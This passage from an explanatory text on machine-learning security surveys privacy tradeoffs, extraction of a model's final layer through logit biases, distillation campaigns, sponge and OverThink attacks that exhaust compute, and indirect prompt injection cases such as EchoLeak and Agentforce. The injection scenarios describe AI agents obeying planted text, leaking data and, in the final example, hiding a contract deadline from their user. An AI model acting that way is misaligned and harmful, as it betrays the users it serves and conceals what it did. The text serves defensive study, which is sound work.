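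Adding noise reduces accuracy. Suppose each person in a survey gives their true answer to a yes-or-no question with probability 73.1% and the opposite answer otherwise, which satisfies differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0. The organiser can correct for the false answers, but if half the population would truthfully say yes, the estimate's typical error is 2.2 times as large as in a survey where everyone answers truthfully. To get the same precision, the organiser needs 4.7 times as many people. Adding noise to a sum over many records reduces accuracy less than adding it to each record, but developers still have to accept lower accuracy or use more data or computation. Accuracy falls most for rare facts, because models learn them from only a few examples. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) describes another tradeoff, between privacy and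 hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods.

Developers have trained whole language models with differential privacy only at modest sizes. *VaultGemma* (2025) presented a Google model with 1 billion parameters, then the largest language model with public parameters to be trained with differential privacy from the start. Google used the same mixture of text as for its ordinary Gemma 2 models. Some developers apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune a model. *VaultGemma* warns that calling such a model private creates a false sense of security, because the method does not protect the much larger body of text used in the first stage of training.

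The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If the same secret appears in k records, the limit on the odds becomes e^(kε). With ε = 1 and ten copies, that is about 22,000 to 1, which offers little protection. Differential privacy therefore works much better for a hospital that can put everything about a patient into one record than for a novelist whose book appears on hundreds of websites.

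### How robustness can weaken privacy

A developer who protects a model's predictions may expose its training data. Adversarial training lowers the loss on both each training image and slightly altered versions of it, so each image can influence the model more.

*Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested membership inference on models trained with six leading defences of the time. All six made the models more vulnerable to it than ordinary training did. Besides testing the model's confidence, as is usual, the attacker can search for a small change that makes the model mislabel a record. If the defence makes the model resist such changes better around its training images than around new ones, a record whose label is hard to change is more likely to have been in the training data. The size of the leak depended on how well the model's robustness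 carried over to new images, how large a change the defence was meant to withstand, and the model's capacity.

Whether the leak matters depends on the data. Photographs of public road signs contain few secrets, so the maker of a road-sign recogniser may accept it. The leak is more serious for a hospital that wants a robust model for reading scans. The hospital could use adversarial training within a differentially private procedure, and the limit on the attacker's belief would still hold, but both protections would reduce the model's accuracy.

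### Recovering a model's final layer

Queries can also reveal the model itself. Companies say little about how their leading models are built, and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 did not even include the model's size. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered precise facts about several OpenAI models through the customer interface.

The attack exploits the last step of the computation. A language model's earlier layers turn a prompt p into a list of h numbers, g(p). The final layer multiplies this list by a grid of weights W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and so gives every token a score, called a logit:

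z = W · g(p)

The model then converts the scores into probabilities. A vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while h, the width of the model, is usually a few thousand, so only a few thousand numbers determine all the scores in each answer.

Suppose a model's width were 2 and its vocabulary had three tokens. Each answer would be a list of three scores, which is a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one plane through the origin. After two answers in different directions, any further answer would be a combination of them. An attacker can find the width of a real model the same way, by sending random prompts until new answers stop adding directions. On Pythia-1.4B, a public model with a width of 2,048, this method gave 2,047.

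The same calculation gives the attacker the final layer's weights, W, multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix, G. In common designs, changes to the earlier layers can cancel out some changes to the final layer and leave every answer the same, so no number of queries could reveal W exactly.

Commercial interfaces did not return all the scores. OpenAI's showed the logarithms of the probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, and let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, a feature meant for steering the model's wording. An attacker can use a large bias B to push any token i into the top five alongside R, the token that was originally the likeliest. The two reported values, y_R and y_i, then satisfy

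y_R − y_i = z_R − z_i − B

so the attacker learns the difference between the original scores. Each query reveals this difference for four tokens, and the attacker works through the vocabulary four at a time.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of its models. They extracted the final layer of two and estimated the cost of extracting it from the other three.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
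|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. This is an unusually clear violation of confidentiality because the team learned specific information that OpenAI wanted to protect.

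OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested removing the bias feature, refusing queries that combine it with probabilities, or adding noise to the scores, all of which would make the interface less useful to honest customers. If only the probabilities are hidden, an attacker can still infer the scores by adjusting the biases until the model's chosen token changes. Using biases and probabilities together made the attack about ten times cheaper.

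One layer is a small part of a model. The team saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath, which are not simple multiplications. An attacker can get most of a model's value more cheaply by copying its behavior.

### Copying a model's behaviour at scale

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer writes prompts that call for some skill, collects the teacher's answers, and trains the student to produce similar ones. The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts. The student's parameters differ from the teacher's, and so do many of its answers, but it may do nearly as well at the tasks that matter. Companies often distil their own large models into cheaper ones.

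In 2026, American laboratories reported that competitors were doing this to their models on a large scale. In February, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed intended to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. The same month, according to Defense One (2026), OpenAI told members of a US House committee that it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models.

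Anthropic gave the most detailed figures in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), where it accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September it accused Alibaba of a much larger campaign, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

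| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | When Anthropic reported them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, from May to July 2026 | September 2026 |

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using network addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Services that resell access helped hide the customers, and one ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

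Distillation can harm people other than the model's owner. Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed live conversations with their own customers to Claude and used the replies as training data. Some conversations contained sensitive information, which reached a company the customers had not chosen to deal with. Distillation can also take some of the teacher's training data along with the model. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that a teacher may recite memorised examples in its answers, and the student then trains on them.

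It is less clear how much the copied answers helped. In a joint advisory, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models and call distillation the core of those companies' development strategy. They say that DeepSeek used American models to train R1 and V3. However, their list of these models includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, months after R1, so DeepSeek cannot have used every model on the list to train the original R1. In July, Sokhansanj (2026) had pointed out in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that DeepSeek's models were among China's strongest, although Anthropic had counted far fewer exchanges for DeepSeek than for the other two laboratories. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American campaign as a sign of unease about China's progress, especially with open models.

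### Security violation or breach of contract

Everyone agrees that these campaigns broke the providers' terms of service, but there is disagreement about whether they also violated security. The three agencies issued their warning as a cybersecurity advisory, and Anthropic calls the campaigns attacks. In April, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would authorise sanctions against those responsible. But Google, which also counts distillation as an attack, wrote that such attacks "do not threaten the confidentiality, availability, or integrity of AI services" and typically pose no risk to average users.

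Sokhansanj argues that "theft" is the wrong word for distillation because the distiller never obtains the parameters or the source code. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret, and anyone with an account can read a model's ordinary answers. Copyright doesn't protect those answers either if they lack enough human authorship. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation to reverse engineering, which studies how a product behaves without opening it up, and considers contract law the main area of legal dispute.

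The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, might still apply to how distillers gain access to a model. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court interpreted the law to depend on whether someone was allowed to access the information, not on why they wanted it. Under that reading, a customer with a genuine account who trains a rival model has generally broken only a contract. Someone who returns under a false name after the provider has banned them may have broken the law. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (Lee, 2026) likewise treats the legal question as depending on how the distiller accessed the teacher model and what limits governed that access.

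Under the definition of confidentiality, cases also divide by whether the recipient was entitled to the answers. A customer who buys answers from a provider is entitled to them, so using them to train a rival model breaks a rule about use. However, Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so a company there that gets access through false accounts receives answers it was not entitled to. That is a failure of access control, even though none of the answers contains anything secret. Both cases can count as security incidents under the US Code, whose definition includes violations of acceptable-use policies.

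The case for calling distillation a breach of confidentiality is stronger when it extracts hidden reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is excellent training data, and some providers show customers little or none of it. Sokhansanj wrote that the case would be different if distillers could obtain full non-public reasoning, but saw no evidence that they had. Anthropic had already reported in February that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. In October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic said that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, which implies that they had been getting some. The figure doesn't show how much of that text Anthropic had meant to hide. Some of it may have been reasoning that Claude wrote on request,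 as when DeepSeek asked it to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer.

Differential privacy can protect training data because a model can be useful without depending much on any one patient's record. Providers have nothing like it to protect a model's behaviour, because that behaviour is what customers pay for, and an answer good enough for a customer is usually good enough to train a copy on. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) describes defences as at an early stage and proposes that anyone testing one should state how many queries the attacker can send, how much data the attacker has and what the interface returns.

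Providers look for patterns across many accounts, such as coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on a request for careful data analysis that would be innocent on its own. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. However, Anthropic can only count the distillers it recognises. A 90% cut to a campaign of 151 million exchanges would still leave 15 million, almost as many as the three February campaigns together.

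The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that training on them is less useful. This protects the model's confidentiality by making its answers less reliable. If a provider mistakes an honest customer for a distiller, that customer gets worse answers and has no way of knowing.

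## Inputs that exhaust a model

An attacker can deny people timely access to a service by sending more requests than it can handle. With a learned model, a few requests may be enough if each takes far more computation than usual. Vassilev and colleagues count these energy-latency attacks as availability violations. The attacker needs only permission to send queries.

A typical image classifier does almost the same arithmetic for every picture. A language model runs its whole network again for each token it writes, so its work depends on how much it writes, which in turn depends on the input. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of one request as

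cost ≈ κ · (L_in + L_r + L_out)

where κ is the cost per token and the three lengths are those of the prompt, the model's hidden reasoning and its answer. A provider that limits the size of requests limits only L_in. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, compare these attacks to an older kind in which an input of ordinary size drives a search or sorting routine into its slowest case. Filters that count requests or measure their size miss both.

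### Sponge examples

In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) searched for inputs that use as much time and energy as possible without being longer than normal ones. Language models are vulnerable partly because they split text into tokens, and unusual text can produce more tokens than normal text of the same length. The 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, but one typing error turns it into seven, and 16 characters of alternating letters and slashes become 16 tokens. Odd input can also make a translation model produce a very long output. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, and an input that leaves fewer zeros inside the network reduces that saving.

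The search imitates evolution:

1. Start with a pool of random texts.
2. Run each one through the model and measure the time or energy it takes.
3. Keep the costliest 10%.
4. Create new texts by joining the beginning of one survivor to the end of another and changing some words at random, then return to step 2.

An attacker can do all of this with no information except how long the model takes to reply. The results below come from a stronger version of the attack, which estimated the work from the model's internals. The figures compare each input with natural text of the same length, both run on a graphics processor.

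| Task | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge | Time, sponge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 1.9× | 2.1× | 1.3× |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 13.5× | 26.6× | 20.6× |
| English to French | 2.7× | 4.3× | 3.9× |
| English to German | 1.4× | 30.8× | 26.5× |

On the pronoun task, random characters did half as much damage as inputs found by search. Sponges made for one translator also worked on others the attacker had never queried, although they raised energy use only two- to threefold. Because image classifiers scale every picture to the same size, the best sponges raised their energy use by just 1 to 3%, and only on a simulated chip that skips zeros.

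Shumailov and colleagues then attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service, knowing nothing about its design. Their requests were 50 characters long, although the service accepted up to 10,000. The service took about 1 millisecond on average to translate natural text and 6 seconds to translate the worst sponge, 6,000 times as long. Some translations ran to thousands of characters, and the service gave its answers confidence scores above 0.9.

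The factor of 6,000 may partly reflect an unusually fast baseline, because the team suspected that Azure stored earlier translations and could return them almost instantly. On their own machines, the largest slowdown was 43-fold. To avoid disrupting the service, they sent Azure one request at a time, at night. The experiment showed that an attacker can make single requests very slow, but the team did not test whether other customers would have had to wait.

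### Long reasoning behind a correct answer

In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) found a way to lengthen a model's hidden reasoning without making its answer worse. The attacker hides a puzzle in a web page that a chatbot will read while answering someone's question. The model solves the puzzle, then answers the question as usual.

Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, so the puzzles that people find hardest are not the most effective at exhausting a model. Kumar and colleagues suggest that long tasks with many small, checkable steps work best because the model keeps finding errors and going back. They mostly used calculations of expected reward over a series of choices. To get the model to do these calculations, they also gave it a use for the result, such as adding one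 harmless word to its answer depending on the outcome.

The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens per question on SQuAD, a set of factual questions about short passages.

| Model | Tokens, normal | Tokens, attacked | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 160 | 7,440 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 160 | 6,120 | 97% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 220 | 4,450 | 100% | 100% |
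| GPT-5 | 150 | 2,940 | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 | 140 | 2,870 | 97% | 98% |

The attack made o1's reasoning 46 times as long. At 100 tokens per second, an answer that used to take 2 seconds would take 75.

Kumar and colleagues give GPT-5's price as $10 per million output tokens, which include reasoning. Its answers to these questions averaged 20 tokens, so each request cost

(150 + 20) × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.0017

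before the attack and

(2,940 + 20) × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.0296

during it, leaving aside the charge for reading the input. A company that answers a million such questions a day would pay $1,700 for them. If a tenth of the questions drew on a poisoned page, it would pay about $4,500. Newer models can cost more to attack. On another set of questions, Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, which at $50 per million comes to almost 20 cents per question.

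In these tests the attacks left the integrity of the answers intact but made the service slower and more expensive. A developer who monitors only accuracy would see nothing wrong. The same was true of coding agents that read a poisoned instruction file. OpenAI's Codex used 4.3 times as many reasoning tokens as normal, and the open-source OpenCode used 12.7 times as many, yet every program they wrote passed its tests. *Clawdrain* (2026), which studies similar attacks on agents, notes that evaluations rarely measure resource use separately from task completion and correctness.

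The attack violated integrity in some tests by lowering accuracy. Grok's accuracy on SQuAD fell from 100% to 90%, and Claude 3.7's accuracy on short murder mysteries fell from 80% to 66%, though that test had only 50 questions. If integrity is defined more broadly as freedom from unauthorized steering, the attack always violates it, because the attacker decides what the model's computing time is used for.

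Attackers can also send costly prompts themselves. Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write short, natural-sounding prompts that cause very long reasoning. Across several reasoning models, the prompts produced about 19,000 reasoning tokens on average, and the responses were six to seven times as long as those to ordinary queries. In a simulation where 10% of requests were malicious and responses could not exceed 32,000 tokens, attackers used 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the number of honest requests served. If a fraction p of requests each take r times the normal work, their share of the total is

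p · r / (p · r + 1 − p)

so the simulated attack requests must have taken about 16 times as much computing time as honest ones.

Agents give attackers more opportunity to exhaust a model, because one task can involve many calls to it. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) describes a malicious tool whose replies make an agent call it repeatedly before completing the task. Gu and colleagues report that this attack produced chains of more than 60,000 tokens and multiplied the cost of a query by up to 658.

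### Safeguards that refuse legitimate requests

An attacker can also deny service without increasing the model's computation. Many providers screen requests with a safety classifier, a second model that blocks harmful ones. If an attacker can make it label ordinary requests as harmful, the classifier blocks legitimate users, much as a poisoned spam filter blocks legitimate mail.

In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) attacked Llama Guard 3, a classifier whose parameters are public. They used those parameters to find harmless-looking texts, about 30 characters long, that made the classifier reject any request containing them. One text blocked over 97% of legitimate requests, on subjects from programming to mathematics.

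The attacker must first get the text into the victim's requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest tampering with a settings file on the victim's computer, or tricking the victim into using a malicious prompt template. An attacker who can edit the victim's files could disable the program instead, but a refusal is less conspicuous, and the victim may well blame the provider's rules for it.

Refusals take little time or compute, so a monitor that looks for requests that are slow or use a lot of compute would not detect this attack. The provider would have to notice that one customer's refusals had risen sharply. The provider could make the classifier more lenient, but then more harmful requests would get through.

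### Defences and their cost to honest users

Limiting the work per request is the most direct defence against inputs that exhaust a model. Shumailov and colleagues propose measuring how much time or energy natural inputs take, setting a threshold, and returning an error when a request exceeds it. Schneider's monitor can enforce such a limit.

The limit also caps the damage one request can do. If a typical translation takes 20 tokens and the limit is 600, an attacker can make the output at most 30 times as long as usual. Lowering the limit to 100 reduces that to 5 times, but cuts off legitimate translations that need more. According to a count cited by Gu and colleagues, 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models had limits between 500 and 600 tokens, far above the length of typical outputs. Reported slowdowns therefore often depend as much on the developer's settings as on the attacker's skill.

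A limit must also apply before the step that takes the most computation. Some object detectors propose many overlapping boxes around possible objects, then compare the boxes with one another to remove duplicates. Capping the number of boxes that remain afterwards does not reduce the number of comparisons. For a language model, capping the number of output tokens limits the computation used to generate them, since each token takes one step. An instruction to be brief does not enforce a limit, because the model may still produce a long output.

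Hard limits work without recognising attacks, which detectors often miss. The prompts of Liu and colleagues got past a combined check of inputs and outputs 98.4% of the time, and none of the three commercial and open-source filters that Kumar and colleagues tried flagged their puzzles. But nobody knows in advance how much reasoning a hard question needs, so a strict limit mostly hurts people with difficult requests. A request that hits the limit also goes unanswered, which is acceptable if the attacker sent it, but in OverThink the sender is an honest user whose chatbot read a poisoned page.

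For agents, the limit has to cover the whole task, because a limit on each response doesn't restrict how many responses the agent produces. *OTora* (2026) points out that tight limits cut off legitimate long tasks, while loose ones allow attacks that waste a little at each step.

Per-user budgets address attackers who send many requests. Shumailov and colleagues note that the usual limits on the number of requests fail against sponges, which increase the work in each request. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) suggests limiting tokens per user or session instead. A token limit restricts honest customers who need a lot of computation, and attackers can open more accounts. It can also help an attacker who plants puzzles in web pages, because the puzzles use up the victim's budget. With a daily budget of 100,000 output tokens, a GPT-5 user could ask roughly 590 of the SQuAD questions, but only about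 34 if every passage were poisoned.

Caching, or storing answers for reuse, reduces the computation needed for repeated requests. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that it weakened their attack on Azure, because slow inputs became fast when they sent them again. Their search kept finding new slow inputs, so caching slowed the attack without stopping it. Honest users may get outdated answers from a cache. If users share one, a fast reply can also reveal that someone else has asked the same question, so caching protects availability but weakens confidentiality.

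Providers can also charge for the work each request causes. Under a flat subscription, an attacker pays nothing extra for a prompt that triggers 19,000 tokens of reasoning. Charging per token makes the attack expensive, but it also makes honest customers' bills harder to predict. Those customers also cannot check the hidden reasoning they pay for. Per-token charges do not deter an attacker who controls only a web page, because the bill goes to the user or to the company running the chatbot.

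Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the amount of reasoning from the user's question alone, before the model reads any outside material, so that an attacker's page cannot change it. However, a short question about a complicated document may then get too little reasoning. They also tried having a model rewrite retrieved text to break up hidden puzzles. In a small test, this kept reasoning to at most 1.5 times the normal amount, but accuracy was 40 to 50%, compared with 60% for the undefended model on clean text.

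### Why availability depends on the whole system

Papernot and colleagues argue that integrity and privacy make sense for a model on its own, but that availability is "ill defined for a model in isolation" and applies only to the system around it. Whether six seconds is too long depends on users and deadlines, which a model by itself does not have.

Even the cost of an input is not a property of the model alone. Shumailov and colleagues sometimes found that time and energy differed by a factor of 10 between two similar servers. How much a slow model delays the whole system then depends on what else the system does. If the model normally accounts for a share s of the response time and an attack makes it a times slower, the total time grows by a factor of

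1 − s + s · a

A 30-fold slowdown in the model makes the whole system about 24 times slower if the model normally accounts for 80% of the running time, but only about 2.5 times slower if it accounts for 5%.

An attack that adds load causes longer delays when the system is already busy. In a simple model of a queue with random arrivals, the average time a request spends in the system is proportional to 1/(1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use. Doubling the load from 20% to 40% of capacity lengthens this time by a third, while doubling it from 45% to 90% makes it 5.5 times as long. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on a system in which a device sends difficult images to a larger model in the cloud. Small changes to the images, within the usual limit of 8/255, made the device forward almost all of them. The cloud's workload roughly doubled, and in a case study with a nearly full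 queue, the slowest 1% of legitimate requests took over ten times as long as before.

Measuring a model's worst case is still useful because engineers need it to set limits and buy enough capacity. It shows how much of the system's resources an attacker could use up, and the system's policy determines whether that use is a violation. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) counts an attack on an agent as successful even if the agent finishes its task, because the extra resource use is itself harmful. If the user still gets the answer on time, though, the harm is closer to theft of computing power than to a loss of availability. It becomes a loss of availability when the money or the token budget runs out.

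A system's response to a failure can also create a way to deny service. For self-driving cars, Shumailov and colleagues recommend a fallback in case the vision system takes too long, and mention draft safety standards under which a confused car slows to a stop in its lane. Papernot and colleagues describe an attacker who blocks a highway by showing a car images that make it stop immediately. This attack denies service to the drivers behind the car, even if the car's model answers every image quickly.

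## Instructions hidden in what an assistant reads

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something a model will read, such as a web page. If a chatbot reads the page for a user and follows the instruction, the attacker has changed its behaviour without having an account. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. An applicant adds hidden text that tells the model to approve the CV for interview. The recruiter meant the CV as data to assess, but the model may treat the hidden text as an instruction.

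### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers know a similar problem. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a site looks up customers by pasting a visitor's input into a command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the command does, and may be able to read or alter the whole database.

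Parameterised queries solve this. The site sends the database a command q with a blank in it and, separately, the visitor's text v. The database then computes

run(q, v)

and takes its instructions from q alone. It only ever uses v as a value, so the developer doesn't have to recognise malicious text.

A language model has no second input. An assistant joins the developer's instructions s, the user's request u and any retrieved document d into one sequence of tokens, and the model computes

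h(s + u + d; θ)

where + means placing one text after another. The developer can put markers around d and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. But the markers and the warning are also tokens, and their influence depends on what the model learned in training. A database enforces the rule that only the developer's text may act as a command, whereas a language model can only learn a tendency to follow it. David C therefore thinks that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. That is a judgement about current designs, and nobody has proved it for all possible ones.

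### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found a way to get private data out of a company by sending an employee one email. The company had to be using Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from the emails and files they can open. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack, which is listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2025-32711. In outline, it had four steps:

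1. The attacker sends an email that looks like ordinary business text but contains instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and writes an answer that contains private details and a reference to something outside the company.
4. The employee's software automatically fetches what the answer refers to, and its request carries the details to the attacker.

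The employee doesn't have to click on anything, whereas an earlier Copilot flaw worked only if the victim clicked a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the earlier flaw in a survey of prompt injection attacks on integrity, confidentiality and availability.

The attack first violated integrity, in the sense that an outsider without authority decided what Copilot did. At that point no data had left the company, and if the employee's software had not sent out a request, the attack would have produced only a strange answer. The request went out in the fourth step, which violated confidentiality. The integrity violation made the confidentiality violation possible, as in Bishop's example of the bank's server.

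Microsoft had safeguards against both. A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions, but it missed this email because the wording seemed to address a human reader. Two other controls removed outside links from Copilot's answers and restricted which servers the software could contact, but the researchers found a gap in each. Any one of the three could have protected the data if it had worked.

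Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure, and reported no known attacks on customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a user's Gmail account. In that case the request came from ChatGPT's servers, so a company monitoring its own network and computers might have seen nothing. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025, and a fix followed in August.

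### The confused deputy

Every step of EchoLeak used access that somebody had allowed.

| Step | Permission it relied on |
|---|---|
| A stranger emails an employee | Anyone may write to the company |
| Copilot reads the email and internal files | The employee may read both |
| Copilot puts private details in its answer | The employee may see them |
| The employee's software contacts a server | The server is on an approved list |

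The attacker wasn't authorized to request the files but got Copilot, which was, to request them. David C recommends an older term for this, the confused deputy, which means a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to act for them. For example, a printing program is allowed to write to any file on a shared computer and lets users choose where to save its log. A user who isn't allowed to touch the payroll file names it as the log, and the program overwrites it. The policy is broken even though the user was allowed to choose a log file and the program was allowed to write to the payroll file.

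The term "confused deputy" describes EchoLeak better than any single property does. Both vulnerability ratings treat the flaw as information disclosure, which was the aim of this particular email. In an assistant that can also delete files, the same weakness would let a stranger delete them. Calling the flaw an integrity violation covers both outcomes, but it doesn't distinguish an assistant that can only write a misleading summary from one that can empty a mailbox. The severity of a confused-deputy flaw depends on what the deputy has the authority to do. David C therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker could gain direct access to every tool the model can call. The term also fits hidden puzzles that exhaust a model, since the attacker uses up someone else's computing resources.

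Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy. The printing program could check whether the user has permission to write to the payroll file. A language model's output depends on its whole input, so there is no reliable way to tell whether the employee's question or the stranger's email prompted a particular action. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason, and cites a simple rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If P(u) is the set of actions the user may take and P(a₁), …, P(aₖ) are those of the people whose text the model has read, the model may take only the actions in

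P(u) ∩ P(a₁) ∩ … ∩ P(aₖ)

that is, those that all of them may take. Under this rule, EchoLeak would have failed, because the stranger had no right to read the company's files. But Copilot also couldn't have used those files to help the employee answer a customer's email. Systems that label data and block particular flows try to avoid giving up so much.

An assistant can act as a confused deputy, misusing its authority on an attacker's behalf, without reading any hidden text. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that researchers at Manifold Security could make Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome, read a user's Gmail by forging a click. The assistant waited for a click before starting certain built-in tasks but didn't check that it came from the user, so another browser extension could supply one. Unlike prompt injection, this flaw has a conventional fix, because a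 program can check whether a click is genuine.

### Incidents in 2026

Salesforce's Agentforce lets companies run agents that work with their customer records. Many of these companies also have a public web form that turns each entry directly into a new record. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how researchers at Zenity Labs put instructions in such a form. When an agent later processed the record, it looked up company names and deal sizes and sent them out. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) reports that the researchers could also make Agentforce post phishing messages to Slack, a workplace chat service.

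The loss of integrity could therefore lead to a breach of confidentiality or a second integrity violation. US law counts authenticity as part of integrity, and a phishing message sent by a company's own agent misleads the recipient about its origin. Zenity reported the flaws in June, Salesforce completed its fix on August 18, and Zenity published its findings in September.

Zenity's attack sent the data out in a way that evaded a control Salesforce had introduced after a similar incident a year earlier. In that incident, in 2025, researchers extracted customer data with an attack called ForcedLeak, which also began with a public form. The head of Aim Security's research team told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak. Salesforce then stopped its agents from generating links to untrusted domains, as Willison (2025) reports. Between the two attacks, OECD's *Prompt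 Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) recorded another injection through public forms, which affected both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Salesforce and Microsoft both issued patches.

The 2025 control and the August 2026 fix both blocked ways for data to leave. This is a sensible way to protect confidentiality, but an injected instruction that changes a record or posts a false message inside the company doesn't need to send data out.

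Meta designed its personal agent, Muse, assuming that attackers would sometimes succeed in steering it. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that the agent runs in an isolated part of the user's own cloud computer and never receives real passwords. A separate program called Sentinel checks everything the agent sends out. Meta offers up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user.

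In November 2026, the security firm NebuSec showed that a malicious web page could still steal and alter a user's conversations and stored memories in Muse without triggering a request for approval. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that the researchers then used flaws in Muse's browser and in the Linux operating system to take over the user's whole cloud computer, including the stored passwords and Sentinel. They did not reach other users' machines.

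The attack violated both confidentiality and integrity. Altered memories could be especially troublesome because they might influence Muse's answers long after it closed the page. NebuSec says that Meta fixed all the flaws before publication, but Meta has not publicly confirmed this. Prompt injection may have played little part. *Meta Muse* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the browser flaw as the first of three weaknesses in the chain, so the page may have attacked ordinary software instead of giving the model instructions. Either way, controls outside a model can also have bugs.

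Sometimes the injected text comes from a company whose service the user chose. In December 2026, a developer found that error messages from Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool contained requests for AI agents to disclose the user's login name, the address of the project's code and the agent's own instructions. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the company called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop sending such prompts. There is no evidence that any agent handed over the data, so this was at most an attempted breach of confidentiality.

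Alibaba saw the messages as a way to enforce its own policy, but they contained instructions for agents to break their users' policies. The developer's checks indicated that the messages came from Alibaba's servers. Authenticating a message's sender does not give that sender authority over someone else's agent.

### How well models resist

Developers train models to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and researchers measure how often this fails. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public contest with 13 leading models from late 2025. Participants could write one part of an email, web page, file or other material that an agent would read while doing a task. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep any sign of it out of its final answer.

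In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the assistant's summary. If the assistant follows them, it changes the mailbox without authority, and the user misses information they needed in time. The attack violates integrity and then availability, even though the message is still in the mailbox.

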